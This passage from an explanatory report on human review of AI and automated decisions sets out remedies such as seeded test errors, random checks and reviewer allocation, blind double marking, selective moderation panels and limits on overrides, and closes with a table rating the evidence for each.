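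Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the output of AI agents. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break, moved to other work or retrained. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could reuse to judge performance, and that reviewers may start working to score well on the measure. The article does not test these proposals.

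Organisations could also seed reviewers' caseloads with known tricks, such as a false copyright notice or an essay padded with invented quotations. The share that reviewers caught would directly measure their resistance to gaming. Somebody would have to withdraw each seeded case before it took effect, and organisations would learn little about tricks that nobody had thought of.

### Random checks and random reviewers

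Reviewers who choose what to check develop habits. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI grader. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes, checking borderline grades or picking tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. A candidate who knew these habits could reduce the chance of being checked by writing an answer that was tedious to read but that the AI would grade well above the borderline.

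Random checks remove that advantage because nobody can know which cases a reviewer will open. As the inspection example showed, they deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. Field evidence comes mostly from outside automated decisions. In 2007 the economist Benjamin Olken reported an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia. When officials were told that a government audit was certain, instead of the usual 4% chance, the share of spending that went missing fell by about 8 percentage points. Unlike most people studied in this research, these officials had something to gain from cheating, but Olken tested more frequent checks, not unpredictable ones.

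Random allocation applies the same idea to the choice of reviewer. If software sent each Utah warrant application to a randomly chosen judge from across the state, police officers would gain nothing by waiting for a favourable judge to come on shift. The system would also have to control resubmissions. If a random judge would approve a weak application 60% of the time, an officer who could try three judges in turn would succeed 94% of the time. Returning each revised application to the judge who refused it would prevent this.

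The case for random allocation is inferred from how officers behaved, not based on a trial. Random allocation also leaves the applicant's result to luck, because a lenient judge still approves applications that a strict one refuses. But it would make differences between judges easier to measure, since each would receive a similar mix of cases.

A related idea is to change the order in which reviewers see cases. In a trial reported in 2016, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested this on breast screening in England, where two people read each mammogram. For about 1.2 million women, they randomly varied whether the second reader went through the batch in the same order as the first or in a different one. The different order was meant to keep the two readers from being tired for the same patients, but it made no difference to the number of cancers found.

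### More than one reviewer

In blind double marking, two examiners mark the same script without seeing each other's mark, so the first mark can't anchor the second. This matters because the reviewers in Ofqual's study who could see the original marks usually kept them. The board averages the two examiners' marks or, if they differ widely, sends the script to a third examiner.

Averaging also reduces chance variation. If each examiner's marks vary around the fair mark with a standard deviation of 4, the average of two independent marks has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Averaging does not remove a bias that the examiners share. If neat handwriting earns two extra marks from both, the average is also two marks too high. The board pays for twice as much marking, and a candidate who knows what examiners in general like keeps most of that advantage.

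Panels take less of reviewers' time if only some cases need them. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, built a system for the volunteer moderators of Reddit communities. A model learns from past decisions how each moderator tends to rule, and recommends a panel when it predicts that the team would disagree. The post then stays in the queue until enough moderators have voted, and moderators can't see each other's votes until they have cast their own.

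Koshy and colleagues tested the method by simulation on comments that several people had rated. On a large set of toxic and harmless comments, sending just over 30% of cases to panels made decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller set, in which 34 online workers applied a real Reddit rule against rudeness, the same result required sending 60%. For 1,000 posts, that means 600 extra readings, plus one more for each post on which the first two reviewers disagree. Choosing cases with the model still worked better than choosing them at random.

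The rule that worked best sent a post to a panel if the first moderator's decision differed from the majority decision the model predicted. Sending panels the posts most likely to divide the team exposed disagreements but did little to make decisions more consistent. If 60% of a large team would remove a post, one moderator gives the majority's answer 60% of the time, and a panel of three only 65% of the time.

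Consistent decisions can still be wrong, and the simulations didn't include anyone trying to get a bad post through. Someone who can predict the model's output could write a post that seems uncontroversial to avoid a panel. Random panels would be harder to avoid, so a platform might use both kinds. Moderators who discussed the idea worried about the workload, and some pointed out that a decision may no longer matter by the time a panel reaches it.

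### Equal effort, and who may override

When reviewers must give a written reason only for disagreeing, the organisation can make the effort equal by dropping the requirement or extending it to approvals. The experiment by Beck and colleagues partly tested dropping it, and suggests that equal effort makes reviewers more willing to object but no better at judging. Equal effort is still worthwhile where a missed error does more harm than a needless objection, and it removes an easy way for the employer to steer the result.

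Extending the requirement to approvals would add more than eight hours of work per 1,000 approvals if each reason takes 30 seconds to write. Reviewers could instead be asked for reasons in a random tenth of cases, and told which ones only after they have decided. That would take 50 minutes. This version is based on inference, and reviewers might paste in the same sentence each time.

Institutions could also limit who may override the machine. In the court records that Angelova and colleagues studied, only a minority of judges improved on the risk tool when they overrode it. A court might let those judges override freely and require the others to refer doubtful cases to them. The study did not test such a rule, so this is also an inference.

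Selecting skilled reviewers would take a lot of data. Suppose 100 reviewers each override 20 decisions, and every override has an even chance of being right. About six reviewers will be right at least 14 times by luck, and a manager might promote them as experts. Testing each reviewer again on new cases would expose most of these mistakes.

Restricting overrides also has drawbacks for the people affected. A reviewer who can see that a decision is wrong may have to leave it in place while the referral waits, and an organisation could give the power to override only to staff who seldom use it. A small group of known decision-makers would also be easier for outsiders to study and influence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest excluding reviewers who benefit when the AI's output is approved. That would address the employer's influence more directly than restricting overrides would, though employees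 would still depend on the employer for their pay. Choosing and enforcing any of these limits is a task for the institutional oversight that Green proposes.

### How well the evidence supports each remedy

| Weakness | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting advice without looking at the case | Judging before seeing the advice | Mixed: several randomised experiments, with some gains and some failures |
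| Not knowing which recommendations to doubt | A warning light for each recommendation | Promising: one randomised trial with 72 physicians and planted errors |
| Giving good advice too little weight | A yes or no at a well-chosen cut-off | Promising: one randomised experiment with 149 loan specialists; could worsen automation bias |
| Missing errors because they are rare | Seeded items with feedback | Moderate: laboratory and field experiments on images; more false alarms |
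| Nobody knows how many errors a reviewer catches | Seeded items at a realistic rate | Good for measurement, if reviewers cannot recognise them |
| Senders know what reviewers check | Random checks | Inference from models, with indirect support from a field trial of audits |
| Senders choose a lenient reviewer | Random allocation | Inference from officers' accounts |
| One examiner's chance errors, or the pull of a first mark | Blind double marking | Arithmetic and marking studies; no protection against shared habits |
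| Moderators rule differently on the same post | Panels for selected cases | Simulation only; measures consistency, not accuracy |
| Disagreeing takes more work than agreeing | Equal effort | One randomised experiment: more objections, no gain in accuracy |
| Many overrides make decisions worse | Limits on who may override | Inference from court records |
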